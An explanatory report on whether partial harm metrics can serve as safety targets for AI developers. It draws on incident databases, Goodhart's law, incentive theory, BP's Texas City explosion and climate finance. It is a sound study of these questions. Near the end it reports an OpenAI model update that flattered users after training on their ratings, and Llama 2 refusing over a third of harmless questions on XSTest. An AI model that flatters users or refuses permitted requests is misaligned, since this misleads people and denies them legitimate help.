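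According to Stanford HAI, the AIID's human editors produce better records but add them slowly, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent incidents. The editors also keep adding incidents from earlier years, so the total for 2025 may grow. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at 8% from 2024 to 2025, although those reporting incidents in 2025 reported more of them.

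A rising count of incident reports could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two opposing biases in the AIID. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure attracts less coverage. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably the much larger effect. The paper also warns that companies' counts of harmful accounts or content partly reflect how much they spend on looking for them. AI databases should be read with at least as much caution as NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety. NASA tells users that the system's reports can't show how often incidents happen overall, according to *The Agent Incident Registry*.

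An entry can also stand for one victim or for thousands. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify AIID entries in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it, and to estimate how many harmful conversations each entry represented. There were two entries for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from a few broad accounts rather than reports of individual cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold, though much of that increase may reflect what people chose to report.

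*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to a coverage figure. It matches 1,901 AI incidents to companies' financial filings and labels each one "covered" or "missed" depending on whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. But it counts a two-line warning as a match for any incident of the same type, and it has no data on what the incidents cost. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

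The reviews count tests, the repository counts ideas about what might go wrong, and the databases count reports, so none of them measures the share of total harm covered. To calculate that share from any of these counts, researchers would need to estimate how much harm each item represents and how much lies outside the list.

### Whether coverage means anything without a total

A coverage figure can look more precise than it is when nobody knows the total harm. A developer that reports 30% has divided the harm it measured by a guess at the total. Unknown types of harm and rare disasters make this worse, because the true total could be far larger than any estimate.

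There is good reason to distrust an exact percentage, but a developer can make many decisions without one. Suppose it knows that metric A captures 30 units of harm, and it finds solid evidence of 50 more units elsewhere. The total is then at least 80 units, so metric A captures at most 37.5% of it. The developer can conclude that the metric misses most of the harm without knowing the full total. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases in this way, as a lower limit on harm. The limit is only as reliable as the records, so the developer would first have to remove duplicates and any harm that would have happened without AI.

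Comparing two metrics is easier still, because the total cancels out. If the total is *T*, metric A's coverage is 30 ÷ *T* and metric B's is 65 ÷ *T*, so metric B covers a little over twice as much harm whatever *T* is. Calculating this ratio still requires a common unit for harm, which is difficult to establish. But metric B counts everything that metric A does, so its coverage must be at least as high, whatever unit is used.

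Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can also be more reliable than absolute values. If a database records 5% of incidents every year, its count doubles when the true number doubles. But the recorded share may change. If it rose from 5% to 7.5%, the count would rise by 50% with no change in the true number of incidents. That increase is close to the 55% rise in the AIID between 2024 and 2025.

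One proposal is to match the claim to the evidence. The best evidence is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. Without that, an analyst can combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree on one, the analyst should give no estimate and report that as the finding.

The total in the disaster example does not reach that limit. If the yearly chance of the disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 26%, the total is between 110 and about 2,700 units, and metric A captures between 1% and 27% of it. That range is too wide for tracking progress, but its upper end is low enough to reject a claim that the metric captures most of the harm.

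Evidence of harm outside a metric can show that it covers too little, but proving that it covers enough is much harder. The developer would need an upper limit on total harm, and neither incident lists nor years without a disaster can provide one. Failing to find evidence of harm outside the metric may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

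## When a metric that captures part of the harm can serve as a target

A developer can safely monitor a metric with low coverage, as long as nobody mistakes it for the total harm. If metric A rises from 30 units to 40, the developer learns that something has gone wrong in its chat product, and monitoring the metric doesn't change the 70 units of harm it leaves out. Using the metric as a target is riskier, because the ways staff find to lower it can also change the harm it leaves out.

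The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. "Goodhart's law" now usually refers to a broader claim, worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. A benchmark score becomes a worse guide to what a model can do when developers train the model on data that includes the test questions, or publish only its best results.

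Some targets work, even though Goodhart's law, taken literally, would rule out all of them. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) cites a company that fitted car windscreens, where output rose after it switched from salaries to piece rates. The job was narrow and easy to monitor, so the measure missed little that mattered, whereas most AI safety metrics miss a lot.

### The condition for total harm to fall

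Whether total harm falls when a developer meets a target depends on four quantities:

- *c* is the metric's coverage.
- *r* is the measured reduction, as a fraction of the harm the metric counts.
- *λ* is leakage, the fraction of that reduction that reappears as harm the metric doesn't count.
- *g* is the growth of the uncounted harm from all other causes.

Total harm falls only if

*c × r × (1 − λ) > (1 − c) × g*

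The left side is the harm that has really gone, and the right side is the harm that has grown up outside the metric. Suppose the developer in the running example halves the harm counted by metric A or by metric B, while the uncounted harm grows by a quarter. The leakage and growth figures are invented:

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total harm at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Measured reduction | −15 | −32.5 |
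| Leakage (40% for A, 20% for B) | +6 | +6.5 |
| Growth of uncounted harm (25%) | +17.5 | +8.75 |
| **Total harm at the end** | **108.5** | **82.75** |

Metric B has lower leakage here because it counts other firms' products and deliberate misuse, two of the places where harm from the chat product might move. It also leaves less harm uncounted. With these inputs, meeting metric A's target can offset growth of up to 13% in the harm it doesn't count. For metric B, the limit is 74%.

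A target can reduce harm even when the total rises. If the uncounted harm would have grown by 17.5 units anyway, the total without metric A's target would have been 117.5, so the target prevented 9 units. But if 12 of the 17.5 units arose because staff dropped other safety work to meet the target, the total without it would have been 105.5, so the target added 3 units of harm overall. To judge a target, the developer needs to know why the uncounted harm grew as well as how much.

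Leakage can reach 100%, as it did when the developer in the earlier example sold its companion chatbot to another firm and all 10 units that left metric A reappeared outside it. Leakage can also exceed 100%. If a filter drives fraudsters from the chat product to a stolen copy with no safeguards, they may do more damage there than before. If they move to a rival's model instead, the harm disappears even from the developer's own total of 100 units, although the victims still lose their money. Only a total for the whole industry would show that nothing had improved.

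A developer could get some evidence of leakage by introducing a new filter for some accounts before others and checking whether harmful use of its other products rises among those accounts. It would still need help from other companies to find the users who had left.

### How effort follows the metric

The condition takes the reduction, the leakage and the growth as given. Economists have modelled where they come from by asking how people divide their effort when their pay depends on an incomplete measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Gibbons sets out a simple version of the model. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit its basis to the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie.

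A worker puts effort *a₁* into one task and *a₂* into another. Leaving out random noise, the true value of the work is *f₁a₁ + f₂a₂*, while the metric is *g₁a₁ + g₂a₂*. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus *b* for each point on the metric. The worker weighs this pay against the burden of effort, *½a₁² + ½a₂²*, which makes each extra unit of effort on a task harder than the last. The worker's best choice is to put *g₁b* into the first task and *g₂b* into the second, so the split of effort depends on the metric's weights and not on the true values *f₁* and *f₂*.

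The bonus that gives the highest net gain, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is

*b = (|f| ÷ |g|) × cos θ*

Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows that represent the true values and the metric's weights, and *θ* is the angle between them. The angle is zero if the metric weights the tasks in proportion to their value, and 90 degrees if it rewards only useless work. With this bonus, the net gain in the model is *½|f|² cos² θ*. The ideal gain is *½|f|²*, so the metric can achieve at most a fraction *cos² θ* of it.

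Suppose a unit of effort by a safety team prevents 3 units of harm if it goes into the chat filter and 7 if it goes into protecting the model's weights:

| What the metric counts | Best bonus | Effort on filter | Effort on security | Harm prevented | Cost of effort | Net gain | Share of ideal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 16% |
| Both equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 86% |
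| Both, weighted 3 to 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 58 | 29 | 29 | 100% |

With equal effort on both tasks, the filter would account for 30% of the harm prevented, but a metric that counts only the filter achieves 16% of the ideal gain. A metric that counts both tasks does well even with the wrong weights, which is encouraging for developers that can't put exact values on different harms.

A strong bonus for the narrow metric leaves the developer and its staff worse off than no bonus. With a bonus of 7, the team would put 7 units of effort into the filter and prevent 21 units of harm, at a cost of 24.5.

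The values in this model are marginal: they measure how much harm a little more effort would prevent, whereas coverage measures how much harm there is. If nothing the team did could reduce the harm from stolen weights, the true values would be 3 and 0, and targeting the filter metric would achieve the full ideal gain despite its low coverage. A developer should therefore ask how much of the uncounted harm it could prevent before setting a target.

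As Gibbons explains, Baker also used the model to correct the common mistake of judging a measure by how closely it correlates with the goal. A company's earnings and share price may rise and fall together because both depend on the economy, but a manager paid on this year's earnings still has a reason to neglect the long term. Similarly, harmful answers in a chat product and total harm from the AI model may both rise as more people use the model. That close correlation would make the count of harmful answers useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't show that lowering the count lowers total harm.

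### When tasks compete for the same effort

Gibbons points out that his version assumes that more work on one task doesn't make the other harder. Safety teams have limited time, so this assumption may not hold for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests measured.

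In an invented example, a safety team with no bonus works 8 days a month, 4 on the chat filter and 4 on protecting the model's weights. On either task, 1 day prevents 5 units of harm, 4 days prevent 10, 9 days prevent 15 and 16 days prevent 20, so the team prevents 20 units in all. If a bonus for the filter leads the team to work 9 days, all on the filter, it prevents only 15 units despite working an extra day. It would have to spend 16 days on the filter, twice its original total, to get back to 20.

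Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this result. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it between a measured task and an unmeasured one. They also assume that time spent on one task is taken from the other, and that the job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured task. The best contract then pays only a fixed wage, because any bonus for the measured task, however small, would draw all the effort away from the unmeasured one.

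In less extreme cases, a weak reward is often better than a strong one or none. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and people do some of the unmeasured task anyway, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

*best bonus = value of the measured task − value of the unmeasured task × effort displaced*

where "effort displaced" is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit spent on the measured one. Take the values of 3 and 7 again:

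| Effect of one more unit of effort on the filter | Best bonus |
|---|---:|
| Adds 0.2 units of effort on security | 4.4 |
| No effect on security | 3 |
| Takes 0.25 units of effort from security | 1.25 |
| Takes 0.5 units of effort from security | −0.5 |

In the last row, the developer should offer no bonus for work on the filter, even though that work is useful. In the first row, the two kinds of work help each other, perhaps because both use the same tools for detecting suspicious accounts, so the bonus for one should be larger than its own value would justify.

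An employer can also change which tasks each job includes. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and those that are hard to measure in another, then use strong rewards only in the first. An AI developer could set its filter team a firm target and pay its security team a fixed salary. This wouldn't help if both teams answered to an executive whose bonus depended on the filter, since the executive could move staff from security to the filter.

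In the model in *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), firms do best by hiring managers who personally care about the results that are hard to measure. The firm can then strongly reward the results that are easy to measure, because these managers care enough about the others not to neglect them. A developer that relied on this approach would have to keep hiring such managers, and an outside regulator would have trouble checking that it did.

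Some evidence suggests that companies act on these ideas. Van der Stede, Vargus and colleagues (2006) studied pay schemes for managers at car dealerships. The dealerships gave the most weight to measures that were less distorted and harder to manipulate, and they used rewards decided after the fact, such as promotion, to deter manipulation. This is evidence of what firms chose to do, and car sales are much easier to count than harm from AI.

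### Optimising a goal that leaves something out

A developer can also make a metric an AI system's goal by training the system to score well on it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case using a model in which a "robot" (the paper's term for any AI agent) optimises a fixed goal that includes only some of the things people value.

They use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose that it starts with high diversity and wellbeing, and that neither can fall below zero:

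| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Content diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community wellbeing | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **What the system's goal counts** | **2** | **10** | **14.1** |
| **Total value** | **16** | **20** | **14.1** |

The goal's score rises throughout, while total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Anyone who looked only at the score, or who stopped checking total value after it first rose, would miss the decline.

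Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, for any level *u* of total value, however low, optimising the goal will eventually leave total value at or below *u* if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every fixed goal that rises continuously with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and for every method of optimisation.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

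- Total value rises with every attribute, and so does the use of limited resources, so gains in one attribute eventually require losses in another.
- For every *u*, the achievable outcomes worth at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute help to ensure this.
- The robot keeps going until it has done as well as it can on its goal, and nobody changes the goal.

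These assumptions fit an AI system under heavy training better than they fit a company with an annual target. A company's safety team can only work so many hours towards the target, and its manager may notice what it is neglecting. The theorem also covers only the end result of optimisation, so it can't be used to predict when further optimisation will start to make outcomes worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a robot's score is a real gain if the robot must keep every attribute that its goal omits at its starting level, and if the goal values the remaining attributes as people do. For a developer, this would mean lowering harm in the chat product while holding all other harm steady. That is hard to enforce without measuring the other harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

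People could instead update the goal at regular intervals. Updating alone does not guarantee that total value will rise, because a badly behaved robot might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score before the next review. That guarantee also requires a robot that wastes no resources, a goal that always includes the attributes that matter most at the margin, and changes small enough for people to keep up with. Under those conditions, total value keeps rising until the most important attributes in the goal matter no more than the next one left out.

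Combining the two changes gives the strongest result. If the goal counts the attributes that currently matter most and least at the margin, holds the others fixed, and is updated after each step, the process converges on the best possible outcome. A developer can't meet these conditions exactly, but it can revise its targets often, because once it has halved the harm in its chat product, the same effort may prevent more harm elsewhere.

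### Strong, weak and benign forms of Goodhart's law

We can't tell from Goodhart's law how badly a target will fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four possibilities. It models a metric as the true goal plus an error, and optimisation as keeping only the cases that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. A developer does something similar when it trains many versions of a model and keeps those with the best safety scores.

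| Form | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays informative, and true safety approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score's correlation with true safety fades to zero, but true safety still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | True safety stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | True safety falls to its minimum |

Which form applies depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the effect is benign if true safety and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and true safety varies more. For example, if the variance of true safety is four times that of the error and the two are unrelated, raising a high score threshold by 10 points raises the expected true safety by about 8. However, the score is a poor guide to which of the very best versions is safest.

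The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Among thousands of versions, the one with the highest score then probably has a very large error. Earlier work that assumed the error was unrelated to the goal found the weak form in such cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which large errors are most likely when true safety is low. In one variant of this example, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected true safety to about a quarter.

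The strong result depends on that single constructed example, so it shows that the strong form is possible but not how common it is. A harm metric could plausibly have the same features. The harm it omits is part of its error, and that error would have a heavy tail if a few versions of a model could cause a catastrophe. If the changes that lowered the score also made a catastrophe more likely, the error would be largest when true safety was lowest.

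*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that the strong form is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI systems hard enough. Any training goal differs somewhat from what the developer intends, and training never achieves the goal exactly. The paper calls for a limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where more of it will start to do harm.

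The mathematics doesn't show that the strong form is the default, because the bell-curve case is benign. The better argument is that a developer rarely knows how its metric's errors are distributed, and the errors that matter most may be too rare to appear in its tests. That is a good reason to keep an incomplete safety metric out of a model's training goal, or at least to stop training on it well before the score reaches its best possible value.

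One simple limit is to reward staff for reaching a target and give them nothing extra for going beyond it. Gibbons warns that people stop trying once they have passed the target. With a metric like A, which leaves out 70% of the harm, this may be an advantage if staff then work on some of that 70%.

### When low coverage is tolerable

Low coverage matters least when the work that lowers the metric also lowers the harm outside it. Suppose the developer halves the harm in its chat product by retraining the underlying model, and this also cuts the harm from other firms' products from 20 units to 8. Total harm falls from 100 to 73 if nothing else changes, although metric A records only 15 of the 27 units of reduction. A filter on the developer's own product could meet the same target without helping the other firms' customers, so a developer that wants the wider benefit has to specify how staff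 should meet the target.

Low coverage is also less of a problem if the harm can't easily shift to places the metric doesn't measure. A target for the number of private records in a training dataset would cause little of this leakage if the developer deleted the records, but a lot if it sent them to a contractor. Fraud usually leaks more easily than accidents do, because a fraudster blocked by a filter looks for a way around it, while a customer whose payroll agent makes fewer mistakes has no reason to switch to a worse one.

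A weak reward reduces the damage when the developer can't be sure of either condition. Suppose a large bonus halves the harm that metric A counts but causes the 6 units of leakage and the 12 units of harm from neglected work described earlier. On balance, it adds 3 units of harm. If a small bonus cut the counted harm by only 6 units but caused 0.6 units of leakage and 1 unit of harm from neglected work, it would prevent 4.4 units on balance, even though the measured reduction would be much smaller.

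A developer can go further and use the metric to inform a judgement instead of tying it to a formula. Gibbons and Kaplan describe managers who give formal measures informal weights, which they can adjust for things they can see but couldn't prove to a court. If the chat figures improved because the company had sold off its riskiest product, the board could withhold a bonus. But the board can also excuse a poor result, so outsiders have less reason to trust this kind of target.

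### When high coverage is not enough

A metric can cover most of the harm and still make a bad target if staff can improve the metric without reducing the harm. In the two-task example, a metric that counted the filter and security equally reached 86% of the ideal gain. Staff might also have a third activity that improves the metric but prevents no harm, such as reclassifying harmful incidents as harmless. The best achievable gain then drops to 57% of the ideal if a unit of effort on reclassifying improves the metric as much as a unit of real work, and to 29% if it improves the metric twice as much.

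Reclassifying is one of three kinds of gaming that Holden, Meyer and colleagues describe. The others are moving effort to whatever is easy to measure and timing decisions to exploit a temporary reward. One defence is to keep people unsure which of several tasks will earn the larger reward, so that neglecting any of them is risky. But this also makes their pay less predictable, and companies would reasonably complain if a regulator kept them unsure of the rules.

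*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring evidence, such as logs, for every safety score and setting a separate threshold for each aspect of safety. With separate thresholds, a high score in one area, such as accuracy, could not make up for a low score in another, such as human control. But the thresholds would not protect against a harm that none of the scores measures.

The most dangerous omission is tail harm. In the earlier example, the disaster has a 1-in-100 chance each year and raises total expected harm from 100 units to 200. Suppose a metric covers only the 100 units of routine harm, and the developer halves that harm by releasing a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes. If the new model also doubles the yearly chance of the disaster, expected routine harm falls from 100 units to 50, but expected harm from the disaster rises from 100 to 200, so the total rises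 from 200 to 250.

An increase far smaller than a doubling would cancel the improvement. If the chance of the disaster rose from 1% to 1.5%, the extra 50 units would be enough, and no developer could detect a change that small from a few years of records. A developer with a target for routine harm therefore needs separate limits on the conditions that could lead to a disaster, even if the target covers everyday losses well.

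### Whether to require a minimum share

A regulator might want a simple rule that no metric can serve as a target unless it covers, say, half of total harm. This would stop developers from setting an easy target on a trivial part of the problem and advertising the result, and it would push them to look for the harm they leave out. A proposal in emissions accounting that companies include at least 95% of their required scope 3 emissions is a partial precedent, though it applies to reporting rather than to targets.

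The trouble is that no single share separates good targets from bad ones. Rearranging the condition for total harm to fall gives the coverage that a target needs when uncounted harm is growing and leakage is below 100%:

*c > g ÷ (g + r × (1 − λ))*

| Growth of uncounted harm | Measured reduction | Leakage | Coverage needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | Any |
| 5% | 50% | 40% | 14% |
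| 25% | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 25% | 10% | 40% | 81% |
| 25% | 50% | 90% | 83% |

A 50% minimum would rule out useful targets in the first three rows of the table and allow harmful ones in the last two. Even the table's figures are too strict for some purposes, because a target can prevent harm while total harm rises for unrelated reasons.

A minimum share would also be easy to manipulate. Coverage depends on an estimate of total harm, and the developer has most of the data. If it left 40 of the 100 units out of its estimate, metric A's coverage would rise from 30% to 50% and pass. Finding new kinds of harm would lower a developer's coverage, so the rule would discourage developers from looking for them, which is the opposite of its purpose. Setting the minimum for a developer's targets as a group would at least permit narrow ones, but the estimate of total harm would be just as easy to manipulate.

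Supporters of a minimum share can reply that developers could manipulate case-by-case judgements about leakage and neglected harm even more easily. That is a fair objection where the regulator has few staff. Such a regulator could use a rough estimate of the share of harm each target covers to decide which targets to examine more closely, but not which to allow. A developer whose target covered less than half of the known harm might have to name the largest harms it left out, monitor them and explain how it would notice if they grew.

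The evidence a regulator demands should also depend on the consequences of missing the target. An internal goal tied to a small bonus needs little justification. If missing the target could bring a large fine or block a product's release, the developer has a much stronger reason to move harm to where the metric doesn't capture it, and the regulator should ask for evidence about this leakage before setting the target.

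## What happened when partial metrics became targets

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, managers there had told a visiting executive that the refinery's injury rate was the "best ever". That rate was the only safety metric in the refinery's bonus plan.

### Injury rates at Texas City

The metric was the yearly number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. It captured accidents such as falls but excluded deaths. It also gave little warning of refinery explosions, which tend to come from corroded pipes, broken instruments and overfilled vessels. The industry calls preventing such disasters process safety, as distinct from personal safety.

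The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that safety made up 10% of the refinery's bonus and "cost leadership" 50%. Managers' performance contracts also counted deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but did not measure process safety. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and managers still raised its bonuses.

Measures outside the bonus plan got worse. Until 2003, the bonus formula included the rate at which staff completed process-safety repairs and other actions. That rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the refinery's process safety manager said the fall began when the metric was removed. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 a year to 607 over the same period. This is only a before-and-after comparison at one site, but it fits the theory that people neglect work that stops counting towards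 their pay.

BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety at all five of its American refineries, which "significantly hindered its perception of process risk". BP also tracked some more relevant figures, but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated. Staff combined these figures across refineries before they reached the head of the refining division, so nobody at that level could see how a single refinery was doing. Collecting data on the harm that injury rates missed would therefore not have been enough.

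The injury target can't explain why the refinery was in such poor condition. Before the 2003–2004 bonus plan, its owners had already cut capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000 and maintenance spending by 41% during the 1990s. They reduced the central training staff from 28 to eight. A 2002 study warned of a possible major accident after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. On the day of the explosion, operators restarted a unit even though managers knew a level gauge and two other important pieces of equipment were faulty.

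Cost-cutting therefore better explains the danger, and the narrow metric helps explain why executives tolerated it. Nothing in the investigation suggests that preventing falls made the explosion more likely. If BP had dropped injuries from the bonus plan, managers would still have had a strong reason to cut costs, and one less reason to prevent injuries. According to consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion, managers also had an incentive to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

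The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), similarly concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says reduced OSHA's attention to rarer disasters.

### The indicators that followed

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the steelworkers' union to develop indicators for process safety. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), first published in 2010 and now in its third edition. It divides indicators into four tiers, which a U.S. Chemical Safety Board presentation summarises:

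| Tier | What it counts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Events defined by injuries, the size of a release or the cost of damage | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Internal use at each site |
| 4 | Failures of management systems | Internal use at each site |

The first two tiers mostly contain lagging indicators, and the other two are closer to leading ones. If a refinery had used this system in 2004, its rising number of leaks could have appeared in the public tiers, provided the leaks were large enough. Its overdue safety work would have fallen under tier 4, which outsiders don't normally see. Keeping that tier internal gives staff less reason to manipulate the figures, but it also means that the public gets the warning late.

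The third edition requires companies to weight events by severity, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. This makes a serious leak harder to overlook in a long list of minor ones.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had wanted a wide range of people to write the standard. The union left the committee writing it in August 2009 in protest at the balance of members, and the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee also lacked regulators, community leaders and environmental groups. The Board still accepted the standard because it contained the indicators the Board had asked for. The Board didn't assess whether refineries that use the standard have fewer explosions.

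### Climate targets with a minimum coverage

Companies' climate targets offer a test of a rule that BP's bonus plan lacked, a minimum share of harm that a target must cover. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' targets are consistent with international climate goals. A company that passes can advertise the approval. Version 1 of the SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard sets these minimum shares:

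| | Scopes 1 and 2 (own emissions and purchased energy) | Scope 3 (rest of the value chain) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near-term targets | 95% | 67%, if scope 3 is at least 40% of all emissions |
| Long-term targets | 95% | 90% |

These rules still allow large omissions. If scope 3 makes up 90 of a company's 100 units of emissions, its near-term targets can leave out about 30 units. Because of the 40% threshold, a company with 40 units in scope 3 must cover at least 84 of its 100 units, while a company with 39 can leave out all of scope 3 and cover only 58. The rule therefore gives a company near the threshold a reason to choose the lower of two plausible estimates of its scope 3 emissions, although this is not evidence that companies do so.

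A flat percentage also treats every omitted tonne alike, so a company could leave out the third of its value chain that is growing fastest, or the third that it could most easily clean up. In 2025, the SBTi consulted on a second version that would focus more on the most important sources in the value chain and rely less on a flat percentage.

Some of the best evidence of a problem concerns emissions that the targets do cover. In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) studied companies that had reported large cuts in scope 2 emissions. Many had bought certificates that let them count their electricity as renewable, though such purchases often do little to increase the supply of renewable power. When the certificates were not counted, the companies' combined scope 2 emissions no longer fell fast enough to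 align with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Raising the minimum coverage from 95% to 100% would not have fixed this, because the weakness was in how companies measured their emissions.

### Debt that costs more if a company misses its target

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, but it normally pays a higher interest rate if it misses a stated goal, such as cutting its emissions by a set date. Under the International Capital Market Association's voluntary principles, the indicators used for these goals should be relevant, core and material to the company's business, so a mining company shouldn't tie its interest rate to how much office paper it recycles.

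Companies report many indicators that they leave out of their targets. *Sustainability-linked finance* (Resendiz, Ranger and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the London School of Economics, compared the official reports of 60 firms in Southeast Asia with the targets in 111 of their bonds and loans. Over 60% of the nature-related indicators in the reports, especially those for water and waste, were missing from the financing targets. (The paper's introduction puts the share at nearly 60%.) The companies often reported doing better than their targets required, but nobody had to verify the additional results to the same standard.

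That 60% is a share of indicators, not of environmental damage. Some omissions may be sensible, since a lender might choose two important indicators over ten that include trivial ones. The finding shows that lenders reward a narrower set of results than companies monitor, but it doesn't show that this leads companies to neglect water or waste.

In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) studied 336 bonds issued between December 2018 and February 2022, about 85% of which had purely environmental targets. They compared changes in carbon intensity (emissions relative to a company's size, usually its revenue) at companies that issued these bonds with changes at companies that did not. After issuing a bond, companies cut their intensity about 7 percentage points a year faster, a large effect compared with an average annual cut of about 6%.

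This is encouraging evidence that a financial target can change what it measures. But companies choose whether to issue these bonds, and those that already planned to cut emissions had the most to gain. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between companies but can't fully rule out that such plans explain the result. Emissions intensity is also a rate, so it can fall while total emissions rise.

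The penalty has to be large enough to matter. In the model that Berrada and colleagues use, a company works towards its target only if the extra interest would cost more than meeting the target. Suppose a company borrows $500 million for ten years and must pay an extra 0.25 percentage points, or $1.25 million a year, from the date it misses the target until the bond matures. The total penalty depends heavily on the target date:

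| Target date | Years of extra interest | Total penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of year 5 | 5 | $6.25 million |
| End of year 9 | 1 | $1.25 million |

If meeting the target costs $4 million, the first bond gives the company a financial reason to meet it and the second doesn't, even though both use the same metric with the same coverage. (The example ignores damage to the company's reputation and the lower value of later payments.)

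Investors sometimes overpay for these bonds. Berrada and colleagues compare each bond's issue price with two theoretical values, one assuming that the company meets its target and one assuming that it fails. The second is higher because investors receive the penalty. If those values are $98 and $100, an investor who pays $101 has overpaid even if the company is certain to fail. In their sample, 36% of bonds were overpriced in this way, which benefited the companies' shareholders at the bondholders' expense. A company that sells an overpriced bond still has an incentive to meet its target, because it would avoid the penalty, but it can profit from the label whether or not it improves.

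### AI scores that became goals

The clearest AI case involves a measure of user approval rather than a safety score. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people excessively and could encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

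OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new ratings signal had helped weaken another signal that kept flattery in check. The model had done well in standard tests and user trials. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the model anyway. Missing coverage explains much of this failure, but OpenAI also gave its existing metrics more weight than a useful warning from its testers. It had made several changes to the model at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

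A model can lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more requests, and a model that refuses every request has a rate of zero. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested for a milder form of this problem, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused more than a third of them.

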